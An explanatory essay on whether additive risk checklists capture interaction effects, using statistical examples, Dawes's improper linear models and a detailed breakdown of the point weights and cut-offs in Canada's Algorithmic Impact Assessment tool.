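# Do Simple Additive Checklists Capture Interaction Effects in AI Harm Assessment?

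## What a point-sum score is and what it means for risks to interact

To produce a point-sum score, an assessor answers a list of questions, adds up the points for each answer, and uses the total to assign a risk level. Public bodies use such scores to decide how much checking an automated system needs before it goes into use. Adding points makes sense when each risk factor contributes its own share of harm regardless of the others. Whether addition works is less clear when factors interact, either by making each other worse or by causing harm only in combination.

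One system scored this way was built for Canada's employment insurance programme, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Officials have to recalculate a claim when new information about it arrives, and they have had about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada built a machine-learning model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the programme could close the "no change" cases and staff could concentrate on the rest. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model four points for using personal information, four for using data from several sources and four for linking to other IT systems. It gives one point for the model's effect on people's economic interests, which the department judged to be little or none. The answers to all the questions total 30 points,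 which puts the model at Level 1, the lowest of four levels. At Level 1, the department does not have to arrange a peer review, notify the people affected or get special approval, and the system may issue decisions without direct human involvement.

The form behind this result is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. The total affects what a department must do next. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for instance, every project at Level 2 or above must be peer reviewed. Researchers have proposed similar arithmetic for other kinds of AI. *AURA* (2025) proposes a weighted sum for the actions of AI agents. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of six parts, one of which is a curved function of likelihood and impact, for use in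 dashboards and to trigger audits. Outside AI, doctors, courts and lenders have long used point scores. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) attribute the popularity of these scores to convenience, because users can work out the result without a computer, see what each answer contributes, and overrule the result in an informed way.

### Points, weights and cut-offs

In symbols, a point-sum score is

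S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an answer and each w is its weight, the number of points that the answer is worth. For a yes/no question worth four points, x is 0 or 1 and w is 4. A cut-off is a total at which the case moves into a higher risk level.

According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that merge many measures into one number, a weight in a sum is a rate of exchange between items, although people tend to read it as a statement of how important an item is. One four-point answer counts for exactly as much as four one-point answers. The handbook also calls weights value judgements, and this applies to equal weights too, because a designer who gives every question one point has still chosen weights. If that designer then writes twelve questions about data and three about effects on people, data can contribute four times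 as many points, even if nobody intended it.

Exchange rates between items allow compensation, meaning that a low value on one item offsets a high value on another. A system with moderate answers throughout can therefore get the same total as a system with one alarming answer and harmless ones everywhere else. This is fine for some purposes, but the handbook gives an example where it is not: an index in which economic gains could offset environmental damage that the analyst considers unacceptable however large the gains. The scheme in *AURA* includes an optional second number that measures how concentrated the risk is, which distinguishes a low total spread evenly across items from one dominated by one or two items.

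### Two ways for risks to combine

Interaction is a property of the harm, whereas compensation is a property of the points. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on whether, or how strongly, the other is present. For example, the department's worst case for the Canadian benefits model is a claimant who was due a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as "no change". Staff make random spot checks of such claims, and an officer will recalculate if the claimant asks. A wrong prediction therefore does lasting damage mainly when the spot checks miss it and the claimant never gets in touch. The harm from the model's errors depends on how well the checks work, and better checks prevent more harm when the model makes more errors.

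Suppose a benefits agency wrongly cuts off 1% of its claimants in normal conditions. Out-of-date records (factor A) alone raise that rate to 2%, and having no officer to review decisions (factor B) alone raises it to 3%. These figures are invented. What error rate should the agency expect when both factors are present?

| Factors present | Claimants wrongly cut off |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| A only | 2% |
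| B only | 3% |
| Both, if the risks add | 4% |
| Both, if the risks multiply | 6% |
| Both, as observed | 20% |

On the additive scale, A adds one percentage point to the 1% baseline and B adds two, so both together should give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. On the multiplicative scale, A doubles the risk and B triples it, so both together should give 1 × 2 × 3 = 6%. The observed 20% is far above both predictions, so the factors interact on either scale.

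If the agency had observed 6% in the last row, an analyst who adds would report two percentage points of unexplained harm, and an analyst who multiplies would report no interaction. At 4%, the analyst who adds would report no interaction, and the one who multiplies would find less harm than expected. At 5%, both would find an interaction but disagree about its direction. Neither analyst would be making a mistake, because whether there is an interaction depends on whether it is measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale.

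*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the standard measures. The risk is p₀₀ with neither factor, p₁₀ with only the first, p₀₁ with only the second, and p₁₁ with both. Additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where zero means no interaction. Multiplicative interaction is p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), where one means no interaction. For the invented agency, additive interaction is 16 percentage points and multiplicative interaction is about 3.3.

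In one real example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% among people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos. The risk was 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.5% with both. The combined increase over the baseline risk is about three percentage points more than the sum of the two separate increases, which is a clear positive interaction. On the multiplicative measure, the interaction is negative because the result, 0.78, is below 1.

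This happens beyond one dataset. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from a statement that two risks interact unless it names the scale. The data can't determine which scale is right. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, say that analysts have to choose it based on the purpose of the study and what they know about how the harm occurs.

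There is a good argument for using the additive scale when allocating limited protection. In the version of the agency example where both factors together give a 6% risk, restoring human review cuts the risk to a third in every office, so the multiplicative scale gives no reason to start in one office rather than another. But per hundred claimants, review prevents four wrongful cut-offs in offices with out-of-date records and only two in offices with good ones. An agency that could afford reviewers for only half its offices could use that difference to decide where to put them. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, and they suspect that researchers mostly report the multiplicative one because standard software prints it automatically.

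Adding points can multiply risks rather than add them. CHADS₂, a medical score for stroke risk that Ustun and Rudin use as an illustration, comes with a table that converts totals of 0 to 6 into risks of 1.9%, 2.8%, 4.0%, 5.9%, 8.5%, 12.5% and 18.2%. Each extra point multiplies the risk by roughly 1.45, so a score of this kind already accounts for much of what an analyst working on the additive scale would call interaction. Whether a particular total leaves out an interaction therefore depends on how its users convert it into a risk, if they do so at all.

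In a threshold effect, harm stays low until a factor passes some level or a certain combination of factors is complete, and then it jumps, so it does not build up smoothly on any scale. The 20% in the table looks like an example, and simple counting supports this. If everyone who lost benefits under both factors would also have lost them under A alone or B alone, the figure for both could not exceed 2 + 3 = 5%. It is 20%, so at least 15 in every hundred claimants lose their benefits only because both factors are present, and fixing either problem would have been enough to prevent their loss. This inference assumes that the factors cause the differences, and that the offices do not simply serve different kinds of people.

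### Ranking, size and decision

A score can rank cases correctly, estimate the size of the risk accurately, or lead to the right decision at the cut-off, but doing one does not guarantee the others.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank riskier cases higher. Statisticians usually measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Calibration means that the predicted risks are the right size, so about one in ten cases with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out badly. The decision at the cut-off needs a separate test because neither the AUC nor a calibration check takes the consequences of mistakes into account.

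In the invented agency, a point-sum score can rank the groups in exactly the right order and still get the size of their risks badly wrong. If factor A gets one point and factor B two, and each point adds one percentage point to the 1% baseline risk, the four groups score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their predicted risks are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The true risks are 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%. With 100 claimants in each group, the AUC is about 0.80 (counting ties as half). A model that used the true risks would have the same AUC, because AUC depends only on order. But the score predicts 10 wrongful cut-offs among the 400 claimants, and there are 26.

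The effect on the decision depends on where the agency sets its threshold for calling in an independent reviewer. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 10%, no group qualifies, and the group with 20 of the 26 wrongful cut-offs goes unexamined. If the threshold is a total of 3 points, that group gets a reviewer, even though its predicted risk is five times too low. The score can also rank groups in the wrong order. If a factor C gives a risk of 6% on its own, and therefore earns five points, the score will rank C alone above A and B together, even though A and B together carry the higher risk.

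Medical risk models can also rank patients well but misestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict heart disease over ten years. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

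*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of dividing by 100 every estimate from a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The AUC would stay the same, but doctors who followed the model would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. An error in the size of an estimate affects the decision only when it moves the estimate across the cut-off, so a model can underestimate risk and still be useful. In a test on 894 women, the original model had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Even so, at every cut-off that doctors thought reasonable, from 5% to 40%, using the model did more good on balance than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one.

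The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which statistics cannot settle. A 10% threshold for surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than nine unnecessary operations should set a lower threshold. The same reasoning would apply to an agency weighing needless reviews against wrongly cutting people off.

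The size test is often hard to apply to AI impact assessments, because their totals are not probabilities. The Canadian tool converts a total into a percentage of the available points, then uses that percentage to assign a level and a set of duties. The percentage is not a chance of harm, so nobody can check the score's calibration in the strict sense. Evaluators can still check whether Level 1 systems go on to have "little to no impact", as the level is defined, and whether it was right to let them skip peer review.

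## What the mathematics says a sum can and cannot represent

Psychologists have found it hard to predict complicated outcomes more accurately than a simple sum of points does. Much of the evidence comes from five comparisons that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. Dawes defended them against critics in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a sum whose weights nobody has fitted to the outcome. The designer might set them all equal, guess them, or draw them at random.

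In one comparison, 29 clinical psychologists used the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients to predict whether each would be diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. In two others, students predicted the grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. The fourth measured how well an admissions committee's ratings matched teachers' later ratings, and the fifth used a laboratory task with ellipses. Dawes and Corrigan compared these judges with an equally weighted sum and with regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

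| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time. They also beat regression in three of the four comparisons that tested it on new cases, although two of those three used the same students. Regression needs many cases to find stable weights. Dawes puts the requirement as high as 15 or 20 per measure, and the study of grades had nine.

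### Why crude weights work

Moderate errors in the weights make little difference. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Dawes and Corrigan also tried 10,000 sets of random weights in each comparison, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against the outcome. On average, the random weights predicted the outcome as well as or better than the human judges did.

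The ellipse task is the most relevant to interactions because its outcome consisted entirely of interaction terms. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity (how stretched it was) and greyness. Extra size therefore added more value to a dark, stretched ellipse than to a pale, round one. Yet the simple sum of the three measures had a correlation of 0.97 with the ellipse's value.

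Some algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose i, j and k are ratings from 1 to 5, and every combination is equally common. Each rating is the average, 3, plus a deviation, so i = 3 + a, j = 3 + b and k = 3 + c. Then

ij + jk + ik = 27 + 6(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac)

The middle term is a rescaled sum of the ratings, and it accounts for 95% of the variation in value. The products of deviations account for the other 5%. The correlation between the sum and the value is again 0.97, although the real ellipses may not have followed this pattern.

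If the ratings ran from −2 to 2 instead, their average would be 0, the middle term would disappear, and the correlation would be zero. A higher i would raise the value when j + k was positive and lower it when j + k was negative. A sum can therefore correlate well with a formula that has many interactions, so long as raising each factor always moves the result in the same direction.

Dawes calls such factors conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on any of them goes with a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. The designer must also choose the right factors, know whether each one goes with a higher or lower outcome, and put them on comparable scales. Adding a grade average of 3.3 to a test score of 750 without rescaling them would be nonsense. In Dawes's view, experts are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. In a study of 193 patients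 with Hodgkin's disease, for example, doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded from the biopsies did.

A sum also comes closer to the best possible rule when measurements are noisy. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) considers an outcome that occurs only when two factors both pass a threshold. With perfect measurements, the boundary between cases with and without the outcome has a sharp corner. As the measurements get noisier, the best boundary becomes a curve and eventually comes close to a straight line, which a sum can reproduce. This argument gives less support for summing answers to audit questions that assessors can answer accurately, such as whether an officer reviews each decision.

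### What this evidence leaves open

Dawes also recommends sums where nobody can measure the outcome, which is close to the position of most AI impact assessments. In 1974, for example, policymakers choosing bullets for the Denver police could not agree on how to weigh the power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, gave the three considerations equal weight and found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it. But Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. Separating the considerations and measuring them contributed a lot to the success, and the choice of weights perhaps contributed little.

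Critics objected to Dawes's use of correlations because a correlation does not reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places needs the best applicants, and a good ranking will find them. I find this convincing for admissions, but an impact assessment usually compares a single system with a fixed cut-off, and a high correlation cannot show that the cut-off is in the right place.

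### How addition can represent multiplication

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. In the invented benefits agency, out-of-date records doubled the 1% baseline risk and the lack of a reviewer tripled it. If the designer gives one point for each doubling of risk, out-of-date records get 1 point and the missing reviewer gets about 1.58, because 2 to the power of 1.58 is 3. With both factors present, the total S is 2.58. The conversion rule

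risk = 1% × 2^S

then gives 6%, exactly what multiplying the risks would give. The stroke score CHADS₂ comes with a conversion table that works in roughly this way, and EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of death after heart surgery, has both a plain additive version and one that reads its weights through a curve.

The choice between adding and multiplying may not matter for ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that an additive score can be rewritten as a multiplicative one that ranks every case in the same order. The two forms are no longer equivalent when a user needs more than a ranking, such as the size of a risk.

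A simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that an interaction can disappear when the scale of the outcome changes. In each of its 1,000 cases, the outcome is the product of the effects of two factors and random noise. A regression on the raw outcome finds a statistically significant interaction. A regression on the logarithm of the outcome estimates the interaction at −0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

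Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if rescaling the outcome can make the effects add. In one of their examples, the joint effect of smoking and asbestos on lung cancer falls between what addition and multiplication predict, so a scale between the two would make the effects add. They warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret.

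With only two yes/no factors that each raise the risk, such a scale always exists, even for the version of the agency in which the risk jumps to 20%. The original points, one for out-of-date records and two for the missing reviewer, work if the designer publishes a table that converts totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into the true risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%. The only mistake was to assume that each point adds the same amount of risk.

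### Compensation and the Human Development Index

Most forms add raw ratings, not their logarithms. This can put cases in the wrong order if, for example, harm is proportional to the product of five factors, each rated from 1 to 5.

| Ratings | Sum | Product | Sum of logarithms (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 243 | 7.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 | 125 | 7.0 |

The second system has the higher sum but about half the harm. Its two low ratings keep the product down, but in the sum its three high ratings more than make up for them. Changing the weights can't solve this. There are ten ways to arrange three 5s and two 1s, and the average rating on each question across all ten is 3.4. So whatever positive weights the designer picks, at least one of the ten arrangements will outscore a system with 3s throughout, although all ten have a product of 125. The designer has to change the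 points for each answer instead, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as many points as going from 2 to 4.

How much this matters depends on the use. The sum is still a reasonable rough guide, since its correlation with the product is 0.80 across all 3,125 possible sets of five ratings. The product is right only if the harm multiplies. If a single factor rated 5 can cause a disaster by itself, the second system is more dangerous.

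The United Nations faced the problem of compensation with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. The index used to be an ordinary average of the three parts. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, proposed a geometric mean instead (the cube root of the three parts' product), and the UN adopted one the same year. According to the UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, this answered one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula, that it treated the parts as perfect substitutes.

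China's scores in 2010 were 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. Their ordinary average is 0.673 and their geometric mean is 0.663. A hypothetical country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would have almost the same ordinary average, 0.667, but a geometric mean of only 0.545. The new formula also lowered the values of real countries, especially where development was uneven, but it had only a moderate effect on their ranks.

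Some critics argued that the change made Africa look much worse than it should. In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, the designers replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the results. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* raises the harder problem that any index combining income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. The 2010 changes lowered that price, which critics already thought was too low.

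Multiplying the parts of an index limits how much a high value in one can compensate for a low value in another, but doesn't prevent it. In a geometric mean, doubling one part still cancels out halving another. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of its parts, so the formula is still additive on a log scale. This fails only when a part is zero, which makes the whole result zero. The UN avoids this in a related index of gender inequality by counting a parliament with no women as 0.1% female.

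The same UN document sets out a poverty index that adds up points from ten indicators, with a maximum of 10 points and a cut-off of about 3. A household with a malnourished member and a child out of school gets 3.3 points and counts as poor. A household that has a dirt floor, dirty cooking fuel and no electricity, clean water or adequate sanitation, but has a car and no problems with health or schooling, gets 2.8 points and does not count as poor.

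### Harm from one particular combination

Suppose a form has ten yes/no questions worth one point each, and harm occurs only when three particular answers are all "yes". For the benefits agency, these might be out-of-date records, no reviewer and automatic suspension of payments. There are 120 ways to answer "yes" to exactly three of the ten questions, and only one of them is the harmful trio. A cut-off of 3 flags all 120, while a cut-off of 4 misses a system with only the harmful trio. A system with nine "yes" answers is harmless if its one "no" belongs to the trio.

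Of the 1,024 possible ways to fill in the form, 128 include the trio. The two cut-offs treat them as follows.

| Cut-off | Forms flagged | Harmful forms flagged | Harmless forms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 968 | 128 | 840 |
| 4 | 848 | 127 | 721 |

A cut-off of 4 misses only one harmful form, but real systems are not spread evenly across the possible forms. If many agencies have exactly that combination, the missed form could account for most of the harm.

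Different weights would solve the problem. If each member of the trio is worth eight points and every other answer is worth one, the trio alone scores 24. The highest possible score without the full trio is 8 + 8 + 7 = 23, so a cut-off of 24 catches every harmful system and no harmless ones. But the designer has to know about the trio in advance, and a designer who doesn't is likely to choose equal weights.

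### The independence condition

Decision theorists have worked out when adding is legitimate. In a 1976 book, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first full account of how to apply decision theory to choices with several objectives. Conjoint measurement is the study of when a sum can produce a given ranking of options with several attributes. The central requirement is independence, which means that if two options have the same values on some attributes, those shared values must not affect which option ranks higher.

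Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the idea with a consultant choosing an office. The consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting to have 78% of clients nearby instead of 70%. A sum can represent this trade-off by assigning fixed points to each attribute. If the trade-off changed with the size of the office, no fixed points could represent it correctly.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives a practical test for the condition, which is whether an assessor can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. Enjoyment of a trifle fails this test because it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, not just the amount of each. The manual suggests two simple remedies, which are to merge the criteria that depend on each other, or to set a minimum standard and reject any option that falls below it, however well it scores on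 the other criteria.

Independence can fail for a single factor when that factor raises risk in some circumstances and lowers it in others. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it. Among obese women, the figure was 0.67. An additive score must either add or subtract points for the therapy, and either choice is wrong for one group. Rescaling the risk can't help, because it never changes which of two risks is larger.

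Berrington de González and Cox say such reversals are relatively rare. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) says the same for two factors, but says reversals become more likely when analysts study more than three at once. Designers of long questionnaires therefore have some reason to look for them.

Independence can also fail when every factor only raises the risk. Suppose an agency faces two dangers. Out-of-date records and no reviewer together lead to wrongful cut-offs, while medical data and weak security together lead to leaks. Other pairs are safe. Let r, n, m and s be the points for the four factors, in that order.

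| Factors present | Harmful? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date records, no reviewer | Yes | r + n |
| Medical data, weak security | Yes | m + s |
| Out-of-date records, medical data | No | r + m |
| No reviewer, weak security | No | n + s |

The two harmful totals add up to r + n + m + s, and so do the two safe ones. So whatever the weights, if both harmful pairs reach the cut-off, at least one of the safe pairs must reach it too. Independence fails because the missing reviewer is worse than medical data when the records are out of date, but less bad when security is weak.

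This problem grows with the number of factors. With three yes/no factors that can only raise risk, there are 20 possible ways to divide the combinations into safe and harmful, and a weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce all of them. With four factors it can reproduce 150 of 168, and with five only 3,287 of 7,581. Dawes's condition, under which sums often rank well, therefore does not guarantee a correct decision at a cut-off. The counts do not measure how often real harms follow the patterns that a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

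### Which interactions a sum can handle

What a sum can represent depends partly on whether a higher total must always mean a higher risk, as it does in the table. If it need not, a designer could give four questions 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, so that every set of answers had its own total. The total would then serve only as a label for looking up the risk of that combination.

| Interaction | What the designer has to do |
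|---|---|
| Factors strengthen each other without changing the order of cases by total | Nothing, if users need only a ranking |
| Factors multiply each other | Set points by logarithms, and use a curve to convert totals into risks |
| Harm jumps once the total passes some level | Replace the straight-line conversion with a table, or move the cut-off |
| One known combination causes the harm | Give its members much heavier weights and set the cut-off to match |
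| A factor raises risk in some cases and lowers it in others | No weights work |
| Separate combinations cause harm, and mixtures of their members are safe | No single set of weights and cut-off works |

In the last two cases, the designer can add a question about the combination, such as whether the system has both out-of-date records and no reviewer, or add an override that sends any system with that combination to the highest risk level regardless of its total. Both remedies require someone to identify the combination first. Ten questions form 45 pairs and 120 trios, and finding the dangerous ones from data takes far more cases than estimating the effect of each factor alone.

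## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds up risk

The limits of adding up points matter more for some forms than for others. Outsiders can check Canada's form in detail because the government publishes the questions, the cut-offs and the code that contains the point values.

The form exists because of a binding policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a work permit. The directive applies to a short list of if-then rules as well as to a neural network. According to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the text, the directive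 took effect in April 2019 and departments had a year to comply.

The official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete the assessment and publish it before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, in case the system they built differs from the one they planned.

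### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the directive. The secretariat has since revised the text, but the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available points | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected effects | Little or none; reversible and brief | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |
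| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Explanation of decisions | General, published | Individual, for refusals | Individual, for refusals | Individual, for refusals |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
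| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most to the people affected, because a person must make the final decision at Level 3 and above. Level 3 is also the lowest level at which departments need senior approval and a plan for keeping the service running if the system fails.

Some duties don't depend on the total. Even at Level 1, a department has to consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A total that is too low therefore removes some safeguards, but not all.

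### Where the points come from

In May 2026, the form had 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 mitigation questions about the steps a department takes to manage the risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
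| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

If the cut-offs are exactly 25%, 50% and 75%, Level 1 ends at 42 points, Level 2 at 84 and Level 3 at 126. The published bands leave small gaps, such as the one between 25% and 26%, but rounding to the nearest whole percentage would move each boundary by only one point.

The data area can add slightly more points to the score than the impact area, even though the impact area has more questions. The impact area covers effects on rights, health, money, dignity and the environment, as well as how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. The data area covers things like who collected the data, how sensitive it is and how many sources it comes from. These data questions are reasonable, but most of them concern how likely a mistake or a leak is, not how badly it would hurt someone.

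The points for individual answers appear in completed forms, such as the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* that Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) filled in for an AI assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. PSPC used version 0.10.0 of the form, which is shorter than the current one. An effect on people's rights, health or finances scored one point if it was "little to no impact" and two if it was "moderate". If the pattern continues, "very high impact" scores four, so moving one kind of harm from the mildest answer to the gravest would add three points. Linking the system to other IT systems added four.

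The single decision question, by contrast, is a list of eight boxes for the kind of decision involved, such as health, social assistance, border control or policing, in the newer wording set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The question has a maximum of eight points, which suggests one point per box. A system that only helps police investigate crimes would then get one point out of eight, and only a system that worked in every field would get all eight.

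### What the total allows

A system with the maximum score for decision and impact and zero for everything else has 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level 2. If it instead has the maximum score for everything except data, where it has zero, it gets 114 points, or 67%, which is Level 3. A system that scores zero on data therefore cannot reach Level 4, regardless of its effects on people.

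These two cases are arithmetical limits, because a department probably couldn't enter either of them. In version 0.10.0, PSPC got one point because the federal government controlled the data, one because PSPC had collected the training data, and one because it had collected the input data. Those look like the mildest available answers, and the 2025 wording keeps all three questions. The 2025 system area also asks about the environmental effects of running the system, and the mildest answer there probably scores one point.

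The nearest possible versions of the two cases therefore have about 64 and 117 points, or 38% and 69%. Neither changes level. The first system would need at least 25 points from areas other than decision and impact to reach Level 3, and the second would need at least 13 points for data to reach Level 4. On the same weights, a system with the maximum score for data and the mildest answers everywhere else would have about 66 points, slightly more than the system with the worst possible effects on people.

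A less extreme but more worrying case would be a benefits system that decides claims without human involvement and gets the worst answer to every impact question. Its rules are public and simple. The data and project points below use the weights in PSPC's form.

| Area | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Worst answer to every question | 52 |
| Decision | Social assistance only | 1 |
| Data | Sensitive personal information from several sources, used to decide about the people concerned, with links to other IT systems | 20 |
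| Project | Intense public scrutiny and vulnerable clients | 6 |
| System | Mildest answers | 1 |
| Algorithm | Mildest answers | 0 |
| Total | | 80 |

Eighty points is 47%, so the system is at Level 2 and may keep deciding claims by itself. Level 2 is defined as having moderate effects that are probably reversible, but the department has just reported very high, irreversible effects. Five more points, perhaps from newer questions with different weights, would move the system to Level 3 and require a human decision-maker. But those points could come from anywhere on the form. An algorithm that was secret, hard to explain and otherwise given the worst possible score would add 15 points, bringing the system to Level 3 with 95.

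Adding the points is reasonable when impact and data scores rise together, which they tend to do because systems with serious effects on people usually hold a lot of information about them. Dawes's work suggests that the exact weights matter less when scores are correlated in this way. The sum is harder to defend for a system that has serious effects but uses little personal data. For example, a system that approved medicines based on laboratory results could endanger thousands of patients and still score very low in the data area.

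### Questions that depend on other answers

The Government of Canada has released the questionnaire's code, in which the name of each scored answer contains its weight. For example, "item1-3" is the first option and is worth three points. These weights are fixed, so an alarming answer to one question can't raise the weight of an answer to another.

The form does have follow-up questions, though, and these can represent simple interactions. PSPC got four points for using personal information and two more because the information fed into decisions about the same people. If x₁ is 1 when a system uses personal information, and x₂ is 1 when decisions about those people depend on it, the points are

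4x₁ + 2x₁x₂

The second term multiplies the two answers, so it counts only when both are "yes". It applies the remedy from the previous section by asking about the combination itself. The 2025 wording has other follow-ups of this kind. If a department says its algorithm will keep learning while in use, it has to say whether anyone monitors the changes. If it applies the system to only some of its clients, it has to say whether being left out could harm the others.

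Each of these follow-ups stays within one topic. None of them connects, for example, a system's level of automation with the accuracy of its records, the dangerous combination in the invented benefits agency. Full automation adds points in the impact area. A lack of measures to keep personal information accurate falls under the data area, and any points it adds there are the same whether or not an officer reviews the decisions.

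Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's rules, the impact level depends only on the percentage score, and a department can change it only by completing a new assessment with updated information. If a department reports that its decisions will have a very high and irreversible impact on people's health, that answer does not determine the level on its own.

Assessors can still account for interactions when they answer a question. A careful team rating the effect on people's finances would notice that nobody reviews decisions based on old records, and might choose "very high" instead of "moderate". This depends on the team spotting the problem, and even then the score changes little. On the weights described above, the higher rating adds two points, or about 1% of the total. If the team also raised its ratings for health, dignity and the harm of being wrongly overlooked by the same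 amount, the four changes together would add eight points, or about 5%.

### The mitigation discount

The total isn't quite a pure sum, because good mitigation reduces it. The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that gets at least 80% of them, which in whole points means 62, has its risk score cut by 15%:

current score = raw score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is 62 or more

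current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is 61 or less

This rule combines multiplication with a threshold. A system with a raw score of 88 is at 52%, or Level 3. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level 2, but with 61 it gets no reduction and stays at Level 3. In PSPC's form, a department could earn one mitigation point by publishing its process for testing data for bias, and that point could determine whether a person has to make the final decision on each claim.

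The discount changes the level only for raw scores in certain ranges.

| Raw score | Level without the discount | Level with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 43–49 | 2 | 1 |
| 85–99 | 3 | 2 |
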